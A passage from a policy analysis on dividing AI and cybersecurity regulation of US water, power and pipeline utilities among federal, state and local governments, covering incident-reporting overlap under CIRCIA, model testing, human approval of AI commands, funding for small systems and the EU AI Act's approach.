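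- Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked at three federal pollution programmes from 1985 to 2000. States reacted to one another's enforcement, but in both directions.

Together, these studies are evidence against a general race to the bottom. Enforcement is more worrying, because a state can quietly inspect less often without changing any law.

The findings apply only partly to utilities. Federal minimums limited how lax states could be in the pollution studies. Water cybersecurity has no federal minimum, so states could in principle fall further. A waterworks can't relocate, though, and it doesn't compete with other towns for customers, so a state gains little by regulating it leniently. States do compete for data centers, which might make legislatures reluctant to impose AI rules in general. Montana's law limiting the regulation of computing, and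 similar bills elsewhere, loosely fit that pattern. But New York tightened its water rules while other states did nothing, and no evidence suggests that any state has weakened utility security to attract business.

### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Evidence on motive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generator companies split control centers to get a lower rating | FERC staff reported the aim directly | Shown, although the rules didn't allow it |
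| Energy developers size projects to stay under a threshold | Dozens of plants just below Florida's limit; Idaho's divided wind farms | Shown, but for siting and prices, not security |
| Generator owners registered late to avoid security rules | FERC staff blamed misunderstanding | Plausible but unproven |
| Operators shared a control room to keep their ratings low | None reported, and sharing saves money anyway | Plausible but unproven |
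| Pipeline companies reported no critical sites to avoid TSA's voluntary inspections | Three of ten operators suspected that some others did | Plausible but unproven |
| Utilities move AI to outside suppliers to escape regulators | None, and some rules discourage it | No evidence |
| States weaken utility security rules to compete with one another | None | No evidence |

The two claims without evidence are also the newest, and regulators have had little chance to test them. Until New York's main water rules take effect in 2027, for example, few American waterworks have a binding security standard that they would have reason to avoid. If small systems in New York begin hiring outside contractors to run their control rooms that year, the state will need to find out whether they did so for the expertise or for the lighter paperwork.

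## Which rules belong at which level?

So far, security rules for utilities have come mostly from whichever level of government already had the power to set them and was willing to use it. Congress gave FERC authority over the security of the high-voltage grid, so the grid has national standards. Congress never clearly gave EPA the same authority over water systems, so New York wrote its own rules, and Illinois was still drafting a bill in late September. People who want to divide this authority more deliberately disagree about who should lead, but they often have different rules in mind.

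### Who should lead?

David Beier wants the federal government to dominate AI regulation. In The Regulatory Review, he lists dams, water systems and the grid, along with nuclear materials and terrorism, as subjects it should handle. He would accept state laws for now, and calls California's SB 53 a good start that a similar federal law could later replace. He wouldn't accept voluntary industry standards, which he thinks work only when companies believe the government will otherwise regulate them.

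The pipeline record supports him on voluntary standards, but his case for federal dominance is weaker. He wants states to keep control over data centers' use of power and water because they have decades of experience with such questions, yet state inspectors also have decades of experience with drinking-water plants. The federal government can lead in tracking Iranian hackers without supervising local safeguards such as the password on a small town's pump controller, which may be the town's best protection against a foreign attack.

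The Mercatus Center prefers targeted rules for critical systems to a general AI law, but it thinks the government's current list of critical sectors is far too broad to build on. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes perfume and bookbinding, and the commercial sector includes casinos. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the economy. Mercatus thinks a 2023 Senate bill meant as light regulation would have covered driverless taxis, because it applied to AI with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. It would rather start from a short list of systems the country can't do without, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed in 2020.

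That is good advice for anyone drafting a national AI bill, but it matters less for utilities, because nobody disputes that power and water are critical. A short list could even do harm there. If Congress ranked systems by the damage from losing each one, the list would include New York City's water system but not Braham's, yet the July 2026 attackers hit dozens of small and midsize systems at once. The CIP impact ratings have the same weakness.

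Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, writing about water in CyberScoop, would treat systems differently according to size. They count roughly 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems that serve most of the population, and complain that these haven't adopted advanced protections that are in use in aviation, finance and nuclear power. Some 45,000 others serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of those fall below what they call the "cyber poverty line", without the money, staff or expertise to defend themselves. Large systems would build stronger defences, small ones would get hands-on help, and the federal government would support both. (Their claim that about 80 percent of water systems lack basic protections comes from a senator's press release, so it's a weak basis for a budget.)

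Dividing systems this way also has a political advantage. Willson reports that lawmakers' reluctance to burden the smallest systems has blocked minimum standards for the whole sector for most of two decades. Tiered standards would let Congress set binding rules for larger systems without first deciding what the smallest can manage. But small systems would need help at the same time, or attackers would concentrate on them.

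One argument for state leadership is that states can act now. A legislature can set rules for every owner in the state, and a mistake such as Montana's failure to define "consequential decision" affects only that state. But states can also do nothing, and attackers scanning the internet for open controllers will find those in states that don't act.

Water industry groups want an independent body to write binding standards under EPA's oversight. Beier's objection to self-regulation doesn't quite apply to this plan, since utilities would have to comply. The best argument for the plan is that people who run plants would write the rules, but the strongest objection is that they might write rules their least prepared colleagues already meet. The body would be more useful for working out technical details, such as how to connect a remote operator safely, than for setting deadlines.

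### How economists and lawyers divide powers

Economists usually begin with a result that Wallace Oates published in 1972. If a public service costs the same whichever level of government provides it, and its effects stay within each community, then local governments will do at least as well as one national policy, because each can suit its own residents. The reasons to move a decision upward are therefore mostly exceptions to those two conditions. Lawyers add questions about who is competent and who answers to the public. For utilities, six criteria matter most:

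- **Harm that crosses borders.** A city that pays the whole cost of preventing a failure but gets only part of the benefit will spend too little.
- **Local knowledge.** Some decisions depend on facts that only the plant's staff know, such as how long the town can last on its water tower.
- **Technical capacity.** Somebody at that level has to be able to tell a good security plan or AI model from a bad one.
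- **Speed.** The level has to be able to adopt a rule, and correct it, before the problem changes.
- **Accountability.** When the rule fails, the public should be able to tell whose fault it was and do something about it.
- **Who pays.** A government that spends other people's money tends to order too much.

Rules about the same AI product can belong at different levels of government. If a thorough security test of a model costs $500,000 and 40 states each require their own, the supplier spends $20 million testing the same software, and its customers eventually pay for it. One national test would save $19.5 million. But a single national rule on whether that software may change a plant's chlorine dose without human approval would be wrong for many plants, because they differ in storage, staffing and source water quality.

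### Testing models and suppliers

Nearly every criterion favours a federal rule for security tests of the models and the companies that sell them. A faulty model can reach customers in many states on the same day, and test results don't depend on where the customer lives. Few state drinking-water offices could do the testing.

Congress would have to create the power to regulate suppliers, because sector regulators' rules generally bind utilities and not their suppliers. It would also have to find people to do the testing. In September, CISA was short of hundreds of people it considered essential, though it was about to fill those vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology has more AI expertise but doesn't regulate anyone.

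Federal testing may be too slow, because a supplier may update its model several times before a laboratory finishes testing the first version. Congress could limit full tests to major versions and require suppliers to warn customers before any other change that could affect equipment. These warnings would need no laboratory work, and they would keep suppliers from changing a model on their own servers without the utility knowing.

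A national test can show whether an attacker can trick a model into revealing a network diagram, but not whether the model predicts demand well in Duluth in January. The utility has to check that against its own records, preferably by running the tool for some weeks without relying on it, and a state or city council can require the check.

### Listing the tools and approving their commands

An inventory of AI tools costs little to produce, and only the utility's staff can compile it accurately. States are best placed to require one because their commissions can order it from the companies they regulate, as New York has, and their legislatures can extend the duty to city systems. On the high-voltage grid, a NERC standard would make more sense because auditors there already check lists of covered equipment.

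The argument for a national inventory is that suppliers sell across state lines, and if a researcher finds a flaw in a pump-control product, somebody has to know which towns use it. But a national file of which software runs which waterworks would attract spies, a concern that also led EPA to stop collecting water systems' risk assessments. Suppliers already have lists of their customers, so a federal duty to warn those customers would achieve most of the same result. It would work less well where a supplier's model is built into another company's product, because the supplier may not know who the final users are.

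Deciding whether a person must approve an AI system's commands mostly requires local knowledge, because the right rule for a slow canal gate differs from the right rule for a fast grid battery. The equipment's owner should decide which commands need approval, and the state should require the owner to put the decision in writing and show it to an inspector. NERC should decide for the high-voltage grid, where some of its standards already require automatic action.

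Owners of small systems may know their plant very well but know little about AI. A state could give them a default rule to use until they write their own. For example, the rule could let software change the chlorine dose only within a range the operator has set, and the controller itself would block any change outside it. That would protect the town better than asking a tired operator to approve every change.

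This arrangement does not work for a company that remotely runs home batteries in many cities. Each battery is local, but one bad command to all of them could disturb the regional grid. No city can sensibly set the approval rule for such a company. FERC's authority is also limited because it excludes local distribution, so Congress would have to change the law.

### One incident, several reports

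The case for a single federal collector is strongest for incident reports. A strange pump failure in Ohio and another in Oregon may each look like bad luck until somebody sees both reports. Congress accepted this argument in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which told CISA to write a national reporting rule.

CISA's proposed rule would require covered organisations to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It then aimed for May 2026, but had to postpone public meetings when its funding lapsed. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was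 still there on November 10. No report of its publication had appeared by early December.

Pipeline operators already have to report incidents to CISA under TSA's directives, as do owners of high-voltage equipment under CIP-008, the grid standard on incidents. Mascellino overlooks both groups in writing that only federal civilian agencies have to do so for now. Because of these existing duties, the industry's main complaint is that CIRCIA will add another report to the ones companies already file.

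Suppose that ransomware spreads through a company that runs a high-voltage control center, a critical gas pipeline and local power lines in Pennsylvania, and that its shares trade publicly. Depending on which systems the attack reaches, the company could owe all of these:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | The electricity industry's threat-sharing center and CISA | One hour for the most serious incidents |
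| Energy Department Form OE-417 | Energy Department | As little as one hour |
| TSA pipeline directive | CISA | 24 hours |
| Pennsylvania's proposed rule | State commission and state police | 24 hours for ransomware |
| CIRCIA, once final | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Investors | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |

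CISA could receive three reports about the same attack, each under a different rule. The company's staff would write the first ones while still trying to stop the ransomware.

In September 2025, GAO asked seven industry representatives, including one each from energy and water, how cybersecurity regulations affect them. One said that their sector already had to report incidents within an hour and would have to report them again within 72 hours under CIRCIA, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026). Another asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Several said that small organisations often lack staff who know how to handle the reports.

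A later panel, in July 2026, included two energy trade associations, one for investor-owned utilities and one for competitive power suppliers. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that the energy participants named eight federal regulations they considered duplicative or conflicting. Ampyx warns against treating this as the view of the whole sector, because no cooperative or city-owned utility took part and many of the findings came from only one or two people. The participants also had an obvious interest in fewer rules, and GAO didn't measure the time or money any of them had spent.

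A July review with the same main title, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), is better evidence of how many rules exist. GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations that apply to private companies, from 37 agencies, and 48 of them require incident reports. But it called the duplication only potential, and how many reports a company owes depends on which regulations cover it. Only two of the 19 regulations GAO listed for energy require incident reports, so most of an energy company's overlap comes from rules written for other industries or for every industry.

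GAO's count has no separate entry for water, partly because GAO counted regulations on private companies and most water systems are public. Still, the complaint about overlapping rules comes largely from companies that already have binding ones, while a typical town waterworks has too few. Postponing a national reporting rule to spare the electric companies also leaves those towns without one.

The burden on electric companies may be smaller than the table suggests. NERC received only 16 reports under CIP-008 in the standard's first four years, according to Ampyx, and none met the definition of a reportable incident. A more serious problem may be that different thresholds hide attacks. FERC had earlier found that utilities were reporting some incidents to the Energy Department but not to NERC.

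Utilities can already avoid some duplicate reporting. They can submit their CIP-008 reports on the Energy Department's form, so one document can serve two regulators. CIRCIA also lets a company skip its report to CISA if it has to give another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. The exception doesn't cover state reports, but a state can reduce duplication by accepting a copy of the federal report, as Pennsylvania has proposed.

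National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the final rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The text was not public in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so nobody outside the government could check his claim. Work on earlier promises went slowly. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security recommended that agencies adopt common definitions, deadlines and triggers, but by May 2026 the department had not reported on its progress.

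Merging all incident reports into one would also be a mistake, because they have different purposes. A neighbouring grid operator needs a warning within the hour, but investors can wait until the company knows whether the damage is serious. One form would serve both if companies answered a few urgent questions first and added the details later. States also need their copies quickly, because they may have to arrange bottled water long before CISA finishes looking for a pattern.

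CIRCIA would probably miss many AI failures. Like Pennsylvania's proposed rule, it counts only incidents that happen "without lawful authority", so it would leave out a supplier's own bad update. If Congress wants to learn about those failures, it will have to ask for separate reports. CISA would be the sensible place to send them, because a bad update is likely to affect customers in many states.

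### Paying for security and helping small systems

State commissions should keep deciding what investor-owned companies may charge customers for AI, using their usual prudence review of whether the spending was reasonable. City councils and cooperative boards should decide this for their own systems. Customers can vote for or petition these bodies, which also know what else the utility needs. FERC does the same for transmission rates.

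Conflict arises when one level of government orders work and another decides who pays for it. In 2005 Congress addressed this problem for the high-voltage grid by requiring FERC to let transmission owners recover the prudent cost of meeting mandatory reliability standards. A federal security rule for local power lines would need a similar provision, because otherwise a state commission could refuse to let a company charge customers for work that federal law required. But the commission would then lose some control over household bills while still receiving the complaints about them.

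Small water systems have the reverse problem, since they have full control over their spending but very little to spend. Oates's reasoning seems to leave their funding to local voters, because a failure in Braham doesn't cut off water in Duluth. The better argument for federal money is that the attackers are often foreign governments, and national defence is a federal job that a town of 2,000 can't finance.

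The cost need not be enormous. Suppose one travelling specialist, costing $150,000 a year including travel, could look after 100 small systems and spend two or three days a year on each. The roughly 40,000 community systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer would then need about 400 specialists, at about $60 million a year. That is a fifth of what the Water Cyber Shield Act would authorise each year for drinking water alone, and less than $3 a year for each person those systems serve. The estimate leaves out new equipment, and hiring might be harder than funding because the specialists would need to understand both pumps and networks.

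The specialists should work for state agencies or rural water associations, whose staff already know the operators. The Agriculture Department already pays for similar technicians, called "circuit riders", who travel among rural water systems. Federal officials could attach a short list of conditions to the help, such as changing default passwords. Congress may authorise the programme and never fund it, as it has done with earlier help for water systems, so states would be unwise to wait for it.

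### The rules by level

| Rule | Who should set it | Who should check or deliver it | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests of AI models and suppliers | Congress, through a federal agency | The agency tests the product; the utility checks it on its own plant | Models change faster than federal agencies can test them |
| Inventory of AI tools | State legislature or commission; NERC and FERC for the high-voltage grid | Commission staff, state inspectors or NERC's auditors | Suppliers cross state lines |
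| Human approval of commands | The owner, under a state duty to decide in writing; NERC and FERC for the high-voltage grid | State inspectors, commission staff or NERC's auditors | Small owners know little about AI |
| Incident reporting | Congress, through CISA | CISA, with prompt copies to states and sector regulators | Each regulator wants different facts at a different time |
| Recovery of costs | State commission, city council or cooperative board; FERC for transmission | The same bodies | Federal rules can create costs that local officials didn't choose |
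| Help for small systems | Congress provides the money and a few conditions | State agencies and water associations | Congress often doesn't provide the money |

The most frequent conflict is between speed and technical capacity. States can usually act sooner, but federal agencies can more easily afford specialists. Beier's treatment of California's law suggests a solution. A state could adopt a supplier-notice rule now and write it to expire when an equally strong federal rule takes effect. Companies would face some differences between states for a few years, which seems acceptable. The requirement of equal strength matters because Congress replaced Vermont's food-labelling law with a weaker one.

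Secrecy also conflicts with accountability at every level. Voters can't judge a council that keeps its control-room weaknesses secret, but publishing them would be foolish. An independent inspector can partly solve this by publishing only whether the utility passed and how long it took to fix any problems.

### How the European Union divides the job

The European Union sets more of the rules centrally. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when a utility uses it as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier has to manage the product's risks, design it so that people can oversee it, keep technical records and check that it complies with the law before selling it. The utility has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to supervise the product and monitor how it performs. American sector regulators have no comparable general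 power over suppliers.

Member countries do most of the enforcement, through authorities they designate. They generally can't add stricter requirements for the same products unless the Act allows it, because the EU wants a single market for them. This is closer to federal preemption than to a federal minimum that states may exceed. Suppliers register most high-risk systems in an EU-wide database, but they register systems for critical infrastructure at the national level. The drafters seem to have shared the American worry about collecting every utility's details in one place.

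The Act covers less than it appears to. Its 2024 preamble describes a safety component as something that protects equipment or people but isn't necessary for the system to run, such as software that monitors water pressure. The preamble excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. Software that forecasts demand might also be excluded, as it might be under Montana's law.

None of these duties applies to utilities yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm CMS says this is because technical standards and guidance were late and member countries were slow to set up their authorities. The amendment that postponed the duties also gave the EU's central AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so power may shift further from member countries to the EU.

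The EU had settled who would set the rules and who would enforce them, but two years later it still wasn't ready because the standards and many of the enforcers didn't exist. An American law requiring supplier testing would probably face the same delay unless Congress funded the testers before setting the deadline.
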